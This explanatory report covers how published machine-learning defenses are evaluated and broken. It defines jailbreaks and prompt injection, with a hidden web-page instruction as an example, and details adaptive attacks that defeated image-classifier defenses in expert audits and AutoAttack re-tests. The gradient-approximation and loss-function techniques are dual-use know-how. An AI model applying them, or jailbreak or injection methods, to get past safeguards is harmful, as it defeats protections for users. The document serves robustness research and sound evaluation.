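# How often published AI defenses are broken, and what that says about trusting developers' own safety claims

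## What a defense claims and how a claim is tested

An attacker can often make a machine-learning system misbehave just by choosing its input carefully. A defense is a change to the model, or a filter around it, meant to prevent this. University groups and AI companies have published defenses for about a decade, usually with a figure for how well each one resists attacks, and independent testers have broken many of them. How much such a figure can be trusted depends on what it measures, who measured it and how hard they tried to break the defense.

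### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They calculated which direction of change in each pixel value of a photograph would raise the error of an image classifier called GoogLeNet, then moved every value a tiny step in that direction. The difference is too small to see, but it changed the classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon", according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a survey that reprints the picture.

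A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. Attackers usually want dangerous help, but Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) used a harmless substitute in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They defined any output containing the word "purple" as unsafe and tested whether existing defenses could stop a model from writing it. The defenses failed, even though this definition leaves no doubt about what counts as a violation. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can reuse it instead of finding a new one for each question.

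Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model follows them against its user's wishes. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize a web page that contains a hidden line telling any AI reader to print a certain phrase. The injection works if the assistant prints the phrase instead of the summary. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind for a defense called StruQ. The paper also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user works against the model's designer. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user, perhaps to leak private data or send emails in the user's name.

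### What the numbers measure

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the limits on the attacker's knowledge, abilities and resources. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without one a claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits could swap the picture for another. For images, the attacker must usually keep the distance D(x, x′) between the original x and the altered version x′ at or below a small number ε. A common choice of D, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.031 lets each pixel value change by about 8 steps out of 256.

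Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give an example of a complete claim: 90 per cent accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031, when the attacker has full access to the network. Anyone can try to refute this claim, but only with an attack that stays within its limits. Carlini and colleagues insist that if developers promise safety only against changes of a certain size under one distance measure, an attack that succeeds under a different measure may be useful research but does not break the defense.

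The 90 per cent in that claim is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Strictly, an input should count only if the classifier correctly labels every x′ the threat model permits, but there are usually too many to check one by one.

The usual measure for language models is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of targeted tasks, in which the attacker gets the result sought. The choice between counting attempts and counting tasks can affect the result more than anything else. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that if a single attempt works 1 per cent of the time, 392 attempts at the same task have a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of producing at least one success. They found a published comparison in which one method scored 89 per cent with 392 responses per request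 to pick from, while its rival scored 31 per cent with only one. In their own experiment, they put plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

A person, or more often another language model, also has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where attacks on each of two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly. The measured success rates are still 60 and 46 per cent, because the judge errs toward "harmful" on the first system and toward "harmless" on the second.

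Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe a worse possibility, in which a defense screens its outputs with the same model that later judges them and so scores as perfectly safe by construction. They argue that claims about language models are generally harder to define and test than claims about image classifiers, because harm is partly a matter of opinion and almost any text may count as a permissible attack. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second tester may not be testing the same model. A defense can easily look safe by refusing everything, so a safety figure means little without a measure of how useful the defended model remains.

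### One success outweighs many failures

An attacker needs to find only one way through a defense, while a defender has to show that there is none. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that, in computer security generally, observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. A system with no known hole may still have one that nobody has found.

Suppose developers test a defended classifier on 100 images with three attacks, which leave it 70, 60 and 45 per cent accurate. The most they can report is 45 per cent, the lowest of the three. A year later an outsider devises a fourth attack, still within the threat model, and accuracy falls to 5 per cent. The classifier has not changed, so its true robust accuracy was never above 5 per cent, and the 45 per cent figure depended as much on the choice of attacks as on the defense. Measured robustness is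 always an upper bound on true robustness, and further attacks can lower that bound but never raise it.

Even 45 may be too high. The three attacks fooled the classifier on 30, 40 and 55 images, but not necessarily the same ones. If the 55 include all the others, 45 images survive all three attacks. If the overlaps are small, possibly none do. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. therefore both recommend scoring image by image and counting an image as safe only if it survives every attack tried.

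Failed attacks are evidence that a model is safe, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts that draws no harmful answers. This result shows with 95 per cent confidence that the model's harm rate on prompts of that sort is below 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. It is strong evidence against common failures, since a model that gave harmful answers to 1 per cent of such prompts would pass the test only about once in 200 tries. But a model that gave them once in a thousand prompts would pass 59 per cent of the time, so the test is weak evidence against rare failures.

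The calculation assumes the prompts are independent draws and covers only prompts of the same sort as those tested. Kaur shows that a clean result sets no limit for other sorts of prompt unless the tester adds an assumption linking them to the tested sort. This is a serious gap in security, because attackers search for an input that works instead of sampling at random. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the flaw, but an attacker who can search for it doesn't have to rely on random trials.

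Mathematical proof instead gives a lower bound on robustness. For some classifiers, researchers can prove that no change smaller than ε will alter the answer on particular images. As of 2019, according to Carlini and colleagues, such guarantees covered only small changes and did not extend to images outside the chosen set, while the best unproven defenses often appeared to be orders of magnitude more robust. A proof also relies on assumptions about what the attacker cannot do, as Herley notes, and it fails if those are wrong. For language models, Rando and colleagues see little hope of such principled defenses, because nobody has formally defined the harm or bounded the inputs. Most claims about defenses therefore rest on failed attacks, so the quality of those attacks matters a great deal.

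### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks created before the defense or without regard to it. The test takes little effort to run and repeat, and anyone can use it on several models. But a filter that has learned to block only those attacks will pass, even if it fails against new ones. An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defense, using knowledge of how that defense works. Nasr and colleagues complain that most work on language-model defenses relies on old lists of attack prompts, or on general-purpose attack programs that use little computing power and aren't adjusted to the defense.

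An off-the-shelf attack can fail even when the model is still vulnerable. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the slope that shows which small change to an image will increase the classifier's error. Some defenses stall these attacks by scrambling or flattening that slope, an effect called gradient masking. The images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker who recognizes the masking can look for them another way, for instance by submitting many inputs and watching which labels come back. Carlini and colleagues therefore regard success against an attacker who is unaware of the defense as a bare minimum, and as no evidence of how the defense will fare against later attacks. Athalye and colleagues add that if researchers patch their defense after an adaptive attack, the next attack has to take the patch into account.

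The convention of giving the attacker the defense's design comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) explains the second, which is that the system must not require secrecy and that an enemy should be able to steal it "without causing trouble". Only the key stays secret. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The reason for the principle is that every secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily.

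Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning. A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. For example, a defense may keep secret the random numbers it generates anew for each input, but not a fixed random vector it adds to every output, because an attacker can recover that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

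An attacker can know how a defense is designed without having the model's files. Nasr and colleagues distinguish a white-box attacker, who has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, from a black-box attacker, who can only send inputs and see either the model's numerical scores or just its final text. They allow every attacker a large computing budget because, they argue, a defense that can be broken with a day of computation on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors is not secure in the sense cryptographers use.

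One reasonable objection to this standard is that a company with a deployed product can ban suspicious accounts and keep its filters private, and may want to claim only that an attack will be slow and expensive. Rando and colleagues report the view that layered, probabilistic protection of this sort might be sufficient. The company's claim is legitimate, though different, and the company then has to state in its threat model how much time and money an attack should take. A tester refutes the claim only by getting through with less.

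### Who runs the test

Most figures for defenses are self-reported claims, meaning that the people who built the system measured and published the safety results themselves. A commissioned test is run by an outside firm that the developer chose and paid. A third-party test is run by a body that the developer neither controls nor pays for the result.

Self-reported figures can be wrong even when the people reporting them are honest. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that the easiest person to fool is oneself. After spending months on a defense and seeing it withstand the standard attacks, its authors must try as hard as they can to break it. Many attacks fail because of a mistake in the attack, and an author who hopes the attack will fail has little reason to look for the mistake. A firm commissioned to test the defense did not build it, but depends on the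 developer for its fee and perhaps for its next contract. Kaur, who works at a security company, argues that independent evaluation addresses a conflict of interest that better methods cannot remove.

A test's strength depends on its detection power, the chance that it would break a defense that can be broken. Independence does not guarantee this, since an outside body that runs a list of old prompts may well find less than the developer's own staff would with an adaptive attack and full access to the model. Kaur suggests measuring something close to detection power by running the same test on a model already known to have the weakness. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none publish how often their tests detect the weakness.

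### Overstated claims, broken defenses and base rates

A claim is overstated if an outside test finds less robustness than originally reported, by any margin. A defense is broken if an outside test within the stated threat model removes most of the claimed protection. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense with a claimed accuracy of 99 per cent that later work reduces to 80. They say the original result is wrong and anyone citing it should write 80. But if the undefended classifier would get nothing right under the same attack, the defense still provides about four-fifths of the claimed protection. The imaginary classifier whose accuracy fell from 45 per cent to 5 keeps only a ninth. Anyone counting failed defenses should state where they draw the line between overstated and broken, because the same papers will usually contain more overstated claims than broken defenses.

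A base rate is the share of comparable past claims that turned out false. A forecaster who wants to know whether a new defense will last should start with the base rate, before reading how the defense works, because a paper's details are a poor guide to whether its defense is good. Defenses that are broken a year later also come with a plausible explanation and a table of failed attacks, since they would probably not have been published without them.

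In the form of Bayes's rule that Kaur uses, the odds after a test that a system is unsafe equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio: the probability of that result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. When sound and unsound defenses both nearly always pass their authors' own tests, this ratio is close to 1, so a pass leaves the odds near the base rate. A pass is more informative on a test that catches nine in ten unsafe systems and wrongly flags one in ten safe ones. The ratio is then 0.1 to 0.9, which turns even odds into nine to one that the system is safe.

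The past record is incomplete, however. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing defenses, one set out to re-evaluate earlier ones. A defense may have no published break simply because nobody has attacked it.

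## Expert re-evaluations of image-classifier defenses, 2017 to 2022

Much of the evidence on broken defenses comes from image classifiers. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers who specialize in attacking these classifiers published four audits, each re-testing a set of defenses that other groups had reported to work. Nicholas Carlini worked on the first three audits and David Wagner on the first two, so the audits are more independent of the defenses they cover than of one another.

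Most of the tests used one of three standard image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 small grayscale pictures of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small color photographs of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet is a far larger and harder set of photographs. A defense that works on MNIST may give no protection on the other two.

### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017 several groups had switched from trying to classify adversarial examples correctly to trying to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaluated the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers to take this approach. These were nearly all the detectors published by then, so Carlini and Wagner had little room to pick weak targets.

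Carlini and Wagner tested every detector against the same three attackers, regardless of the threat model in its original paper. The first attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. The second knows everything about the detector, including its parameters. The third knows the detector's type and training method, but has to train a copy on other images and attack the copy.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who was unaware of them, and a fully informed attacker got past all ten. Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by how much an attacker has to alter a picture. By that measure, five detectors added nothing, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5 per cent of the digits altered by an unaware attacker, but the informed attacker beat it every time with changes only 10 per cent larger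 than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

Another detector looked for a statistical pattern that altered digits seemed to share. The pattern came from the borders of the MNIST images, where pixels are almost always exactly zero in real images and slightly above zero in altered ones. It was an artifact of the dataset, and the auditors found no such difference on CIFAR-10.

The most resilient detector switched off parts of the network at random and checked whether the answer stayed the same. It caught 60 per cent of the images from the auditors' first tailored attack, and they would have reported that the defense mostly worked if they had stopped there. Instead, they worked out why the attack was failing, rewrote its objective and succeeded 98 per cent of the time. They call this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken", because the attacker had to alter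 color photographs about five times as much, though the changes were still invisible.

One weakness of the audit is that Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the detectors, because the designers had not released their code, even when asked. Carlini and Wagner also found one detector very hard to train, and its designers might have got better results from it.

### Nine defenses at one conference in 2018

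Athalye and colleagues drew their cases from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They tested all nine accepted defenses that claimed, without a mathematical proof, to resist an attacker with full access to the network. They left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed to resist only attackers without access. The only real exception to this selection rule was a method they included even though its inventors had offered it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. They tested each defense under the threat model in its own paper.

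Seven of the nine relied on what the auditors named obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the way a defense is built. They found three kinds:

- Shattered gradients arise when a defense includes a step with no usable slope, such as rounding, or one that makes the arithmetic unstable.
- Stochastic gradients arise when a defense makes random choices each time it runs, so that a slope calculated for one set of choices is a poor guide to the next.
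- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense passes the image through a very long chain of calculations, along which the slope shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

An attacker can get around each kind by replacing the step that has no slope with a smooth approximation, averaging the slope over many random choices, or restating the problem to remove the long chain. With these techniques, the auditors defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partly.

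| Defense | Images | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy left under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0 |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0 |
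| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15 |

Accuracy under attack fell far below the original claims. PixelDefend, which tries to clean an image before classifying it, fell from a claimed 46 per cent to 9. Random resizing and padding fell from 32.8 per cent to zero. Its designers had considered essentially the same attack that broke it, which averages over many more random patterns, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The rows are not a ranking, because the image collections differ in difficulty and the papers allowed changes of different sizes to the images.

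The auditors only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that an image-generating network can produce. They showed that a perfect version would fail, because the network can itself produce adversarial examples. The real version finds the nearest image only approximately, and its errors disrupted the attack that used these examples. A second attack succeeded 45 per cent of the time.

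The two defenses that held both used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. The auditors could not reduce the accuracy of either defense below its published figure. The cascade version had claimed only 16 per cent accuracy under attack, and against smaller image changes than most of the other defenses allowed. Athalye and colleagues attributed the low figure to the

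 strong attack its designers had used to test it.

### Thermometer encoding, from claim to refutation

An ordinary classifier takes each pixel's brightness as a single number, such as 0.66. Thermometer encoding turns that number into a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers started from the theory that adversarial examples exist because networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, which lets many tiny changes add up to a large one. They hoped the encoding would break that linearity.

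One defense paper reported 50 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031, and 80 per cent when the defense was combined with adversarial training. Had it held up, the second result would have been a great advance, since adversarial training alone scored 47 per cent in the audit.

The designers knew that ordinary gradient attacks cannot work directly on ones and zeros, so they ran an adaptive test, using a special attack built for the encoded images. They reported that this attack, which had full access to the defense, left the classifier's accuracy at 80 per cent. But they also tried adversarial images made for a different model, and these cut accuracy to 67 per cent, which should have worried them. The special attack was evidently getting stuck, because an attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can and more, and so should do at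 least as well.

A graph of the encoding looks like a staircase. A small change in brightness usually changes nothing, but at the edge of a step one digit flips. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to work out how to alter the pixels. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they calculated the classifier's answer, but treated each step as a ramp when they calculated which way to alter the pixels. The ramp is slightly wrong at every point, but following it over many small alterations moves the pixels in the right direction.

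Under this attack, the 50 per cent fell to zero and the 80 per cent to 30. The combined version did worse than adversarial training without the encoding. Its designers had trained it on images from their own special attack, which was weak, so it had not learned to resist stronger ones.

### Thirteen defenses in 2020

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defenses and circumvented all of them. There had been reason to hope for better results after 2018, once authors knew they had to attack their own defenses adaptively. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

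Tramèr and colleagues say in their summary that nearly all thirteen teams had tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses and concluded that the defenses held. In their case-by-case notes, however, they found no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks for three of the thirteen. That leaves about ten teams that followed the advice to test against adaptive attacks and still wrongly concluded that their defenses worked.

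The auditors sent their findings to all thirteen teams before publishing and offered them the attack code or the altered inputs to check. Twelve teams confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. This makes it hard to argue that the auditors had misunderstood or misconfigured the defenses. That was a real worry in 2017, when they had to rebuild most of the defenses, but this time code was available for all thirteen.

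All thirteen defenses were claimed to resist an attacker with full access, and the auditors kept to the attack limits set in each paper. One defense, which combined several networks to correct each other's errors, fell from 57 per cent accuracy under attack to under 5. Another, which blends each image with others before classifying it, fell from about 57 per cent in the adaptive test in its own paper to 43.9, compared with 42.5 for the same network without the blending. Most of the thirteen were no more robust than a comparable model without the defense.

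Tramèr and colleagues considered only papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences and chose them for variety, keeping one defense where two shared an idea. They report every defense they selected, including one they had expected to survive, so they did not drop failed attacks afterwards. But they read the candidates as experienced attackers, and nobody can say whether the defenses they passed over were stronger. Breaking all thirteen is strong evidence that adaptive tests by a defense's own developers can miss weaknesses, and much weaker evidence about what share of all defenses would fall.

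### Nine test-time defenses in 2022

Most defenses leave the classifier unchanged after training. By 2022, a newer family did extra computation on every image, either to clean the image or to adjust the classifier to it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) audited nine of these. Here too, the auditors chose for variety. They list fourteen others they left out, generally because earlier work had already analyzed them or because they appeared too late. Two of the nine were preprints and one was a workshop paper, so conference reviewers had not vetted all of them.

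The attacker had full access to each defense except for the random numbers it generates as it runs. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control. Most of these defenses are added to an existing classifier, and the fourth column shows how that classifier performs without the defense.

| Defense | Reported (%) | Re-measured (%) | Underlying classifier alone (%) | Computing time, as a multiple of the underlying classifier's |
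|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518 |
| Closed-loop control | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59 |
| ATLD+ | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Score-based purification | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176 |
| AID-purifier | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40 |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8 |
| SODEF | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2 |
| Reversal by natural supervision | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407 |
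| HD | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46 |

All nine claims were overstated, but the number of broken defenses depends on how protection is measured. Four defenses lost more than half of their reported accuracy, and the other five lost between 7 and 17 per cent of theirs. Those five were built on classifiers that were already robust, and none improved on its classifier (fourth column). Four of the five made it slightly worse. All nine defenses lost most of the gain they had claimed over their underlying classifiers. The audit therefore supports a count of four out of nine if the measure is reported accuracy, or nine out of nine if it is the claimed gain.

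Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The auditors measured only 34.5 per cent accuracy for closed-loop control, against the 50 per cent its designers had claimed, even before attacking it adaptively. They ran the natural-supervision defense on smaller batches of images than its designers had used, which may have weakened it. The re-measured accuracies are also upper bounds, because stronger attacks could lower them. On a fourth dataset, of house-number pictures, AID-purifier seemed to help, with 29.1 per cent accuracy against 10.5 per cent for its underlying classifier, but a longer attack reduced AID-purifier's accuracy to 25 per cent.

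### Why the authors' own tests failed

Advances in attack techniques after the defenses were published explain little of the 2020 result. Tramèr and colleagues built their attacks almost entirely from tools already familiar in the literature, and these attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried.

A common fault was in the loss function, the number that an attack tries to increase with each small change to the image. If that number can rise without bringing the attacker closer to success, even a perfect search will fail. This fault affected the original evaluation of the defense that the auditors had expected to survive in 2020, whose designers, in the auditors' words, "seemed to have done everything right". In that defense, an ordinary classifier named the image's class, and a separate detector for that class then accepted or rejected the image. The designers' adaptive attack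 first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes. But an attacker needs to satisfy only the detector for the class the classifier has just named. The attack was allowed only tiny changes to the image, and it wasted them on detectors that did not affect the outcome.

The auditors targeted one wrong class at a time, steering first the classifier and then the matching detector towards it, and kept the most successful attack across all the classes. Accuracy fell from 30 per cent to 11 per cent. In a second version of the defense, which used only the detectors, accuracy fell from 55 per cent to 37 per cent. The second version's robustness had been overstated, but the attack did not break it. Adversarial training alone would still have done better.

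Other teams reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense. ME-Net discards many of an image's pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest. In 2018, attackers had defeated similar schemes by using a smooth approximation for the reconstruction and averaging over the random choices. ME-Net's designers used the approximation but did not average at each step. When Tramèr and colleagues restored the averaging, accuracy under attack fell from 35 per cent to 15. ME-Net's designers had also devised two new attacks, but both did worse than the reused one. An attack tailored to a defense should beat a general one, so these results were a sign that the tailoring had gone wrong.

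Some developers used a sound attack but stopped it too soon. One team trained several networks to disagree with one another and reported 48 per cent accuracy under attacks of only ten steps per image. The auditors started from the team's own code. Tripling the size of each step cut accuracy to 26 per cent, allowing 250 steps cut it to 10, and trying three times on each image cut it to 7. An attack that did not exist when the team published then brought accuracy to zero, but most of the drop had come from strengthening the original attack.

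A default in AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, misled several teams whose defenses were re-tested in the 2022 audit. They had run AutoAttack on the underlying classifier and then tested the defended one on the resulting images. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original. The underlying classifiers were already robust, so most of the supposed adversarial examples were unaltered images. SODEF, one of the defenses, scores 60.9 per cent on images made this way. When Croce and colleagues kept the altered images even where they had failed to fool the underlying classifier, SODEF's score dropped to 52.2 per cent.

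A few teams argued that an adaptive attack was impossible and did not attempt one. The paper on closed-loop control argued that the gradient through its defense was too difficult to calculate, but a rough approximation of the gradient was enough for an adaptive attack.

Authors could have caught some of these errors by checking whether their results made sense. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

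- a one-step attack beats a many-step attack;
- an attack without access to the network beats one with full access;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none;
- allowing larger changes does not help the attacker.

The paper on one of the 2020 defenses, which used error-correcting networks, reported nearly 40 per cent accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by half of the brightness scale. That is enough to turn any picture into a uniform gray square, so an attack that still failed on nearly 40 per cent of images must have been faulty. The paper included a graph of this result and cited it as evidence that gradient masking was not the explanation.

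The absence of warning signs proves much less than their presence. Researchers began to treat the five signs as a checklist that could clear a defense, though Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave the counterexample of Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and had shown none of the five signs. In one of their tests on ImageNet photographs, the defense raised accuracy under a standard attack from 50.9 per cent to 60.6. When they averaged the gradient over the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5 per cent, lower than for the same network without the defense.

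Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand for each defense. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published image defenses on their own. Meanwhile, researchers still test some defenses with attacks that don't suit them. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defenses that add decoy classes to a classifier. Standard attacks count pushing an image into a decoy class as a success, but this does the defender no harm, so the tests greatly overestimate the defense. The same problem appears in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defenses against attackers who try to reconstruct a model's training data. Researchers had tested these defenses with fixed attacks, and simple adaptive changes to the attacks recovered substantially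 more of the data.

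## One standard attack run on dozens of published defenses

The expert audits covered about forty defenses in five years, since someone had to study each defense and design an attack for it. Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test for image classifiers that anyone could run without adjustment. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they combined four attacks with fixed settings into a package called AutoAttack. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most from leading conferences.

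### How AutoAttack works

Most defense papers relied on projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves an image in small steps in the direction that increases the classifier's error. When a step takes the image too far from the original, the attack pulls it back to the nearest permitted point. Croce and Hein traced many misleading results to the method's step length, which the tester fixes in advance, and to its formula for the error.

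The first two attacks in AutoAttack are versions of PGD that adjust their step length automatically. They start with steps twice as long as the largest permitted change, to explore widely. At set checkpoints, they halve the step length if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps increased the error, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving it, they resume from the best image found so far.

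These two attacks use different formulas for the error. One uses cross-entropy, or −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. When p is very close to 1, the slope of this formula is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Developers can cause this by accident. If they multiply all of a classifier's output scores by 1,000, its decisions stay the same because the highest score is still the highest, but p moves so close to 1 that the slope rounds to zero.

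Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

DLR = −(z_correct − z_rival) / (z_first − z_third)

Here z_correct is the score of the correct class, z_rival is the highest score of any other class, and z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the DLR is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5. The DLR becomes positive once a wrong class outscores the correct one. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn. One CIFAR-10 classifier was 81.3 per cent accurate on unaltered images and 79.7 per cent accurate under the cross-entropy attack, but the DLR attack cut its accuracy to 41.2 per cent.

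The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model put it in a different class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help, without using slopes.

AutoAttack counts a defense as fooled on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds. Using several attacks mattered for k-winners-take-all, a defense that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and so makes the slopes nearly useless. Its designers had reported 52.4 per cent accuracy under attack. FAB failed on every image, the two versions of PGD left accuracy at 40.0 and 32.3 per cent, and Square Attack cut it to 20.4 per cent. The four together cut it to 18.5 per cent.

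### What a fixed attack gains and loses

With a fixed attack, testers don't have to decide which defenses deserve their effort, and their results don't depend on how hard they tried in each case. They can test whatever models they can get, which gives a fairer sample than a list chosen by experienced attackers. The approach suits image classifiers unusually well because, as Nasr and colleagues note, simple algorithms that need little compute break image defenses far more effectively than any human could, which is not typical of computer security.

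AutoAttack is weaker than a tailored attack because it doesn't exploit the particular features of each defense. Results for three defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked by hand in 2020 suggest how much tailoring adds, although the models and attack limits were not always the same. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the networks trained to disagree with one another to about 1 per cent or less, and the tailored attack reduced it to zero. For ME-Net, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18 per cent and the tailored attack to 15 per cent. The difference was larger for the k-winners-take-all defense, which kept 18.5 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, while a tailored attack left another model with the same defense only 0.16 per cent, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and do not consider it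 the strongest possible attack.

### How far the reported figures fell

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same image. The table groups them by how much their accuracy under AutoAttack differed from the accuracy in the original paper.

| Drop from reported accuracy (percentage points) | Models |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Up to 5 | 27 |
| 5 to 10 | 8 |
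| 10 to 30 | 5 |
| More than 30 | 8 |

AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than reported for 48 of the 49 models, but the median drop was only 3.9 points. Small drops are little reason to fault the original authors, because AutoAttack takes the worst result of four attacks, one of which used a formula that did not exist when most of them ran their tests. Some had also measured accuracy on only part of the test images. The one figure AutoAttack did not lower came from a team that had run PGD 180 times on each image, with 200 steps each time. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of that result with far less computation.

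The choice of error formula explains many of the gaps. The cross-entropy attack alone brought accuracy below the reported figure for 21 of the 49 models, while the DLR attack alone did so for 45. In the worst case, a model's accuracy was 89 points higher under the cross-entropy attack than under the best of the four attacks. An author who used only cross-entropy could therefore run a long, apparently thorough test and still greatly overestimate how well a defense works.

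The drops fall into two groups. Thirty-five models lost less than 7 points, one lost 9, and the other thirteen lost between 11.5 and 64. A defense was usually either about as good as reported or far worse.

If a defense counts as broken when it loses more than half its reported accuracy, AutoAttack broke eight of the 49 models, or 16 per cent. Six of the eight ended at about 1 per cent accuracy or less. Several papers contributed more than one model, and counting by paper gives seven out of 32, or 22 per cent. Both figures are far below the share of defenses that the expert audits broke. Some of the difference must come from the weaker attack and some from the broader sample, but these results don't show how much comes from each.

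The sample is also incomplete, because several authors did not reply when Croce and Hein asked for their models, or could not supply even the code. If weak defenses are less likely to be shared, the true record is worse than the table suggests.

Defenses that make random choices did worse. Accuracy was more than 10 points below the reported figure in seven of nine results, and more than 25 points below in three. But the nine results come from three papers, and six of the results cover three versions of one model, each tested at two attack limits. That model's designers had published some of their results only as graphs, so Croce and Hein estimated the reported figures from tables in a later version of the paper. Croce and Hein also changed the standard attack for these defenses. They dropped FAB, which doesn't suit random defenses, and averaged each slope over 20 calculations.

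### What held up

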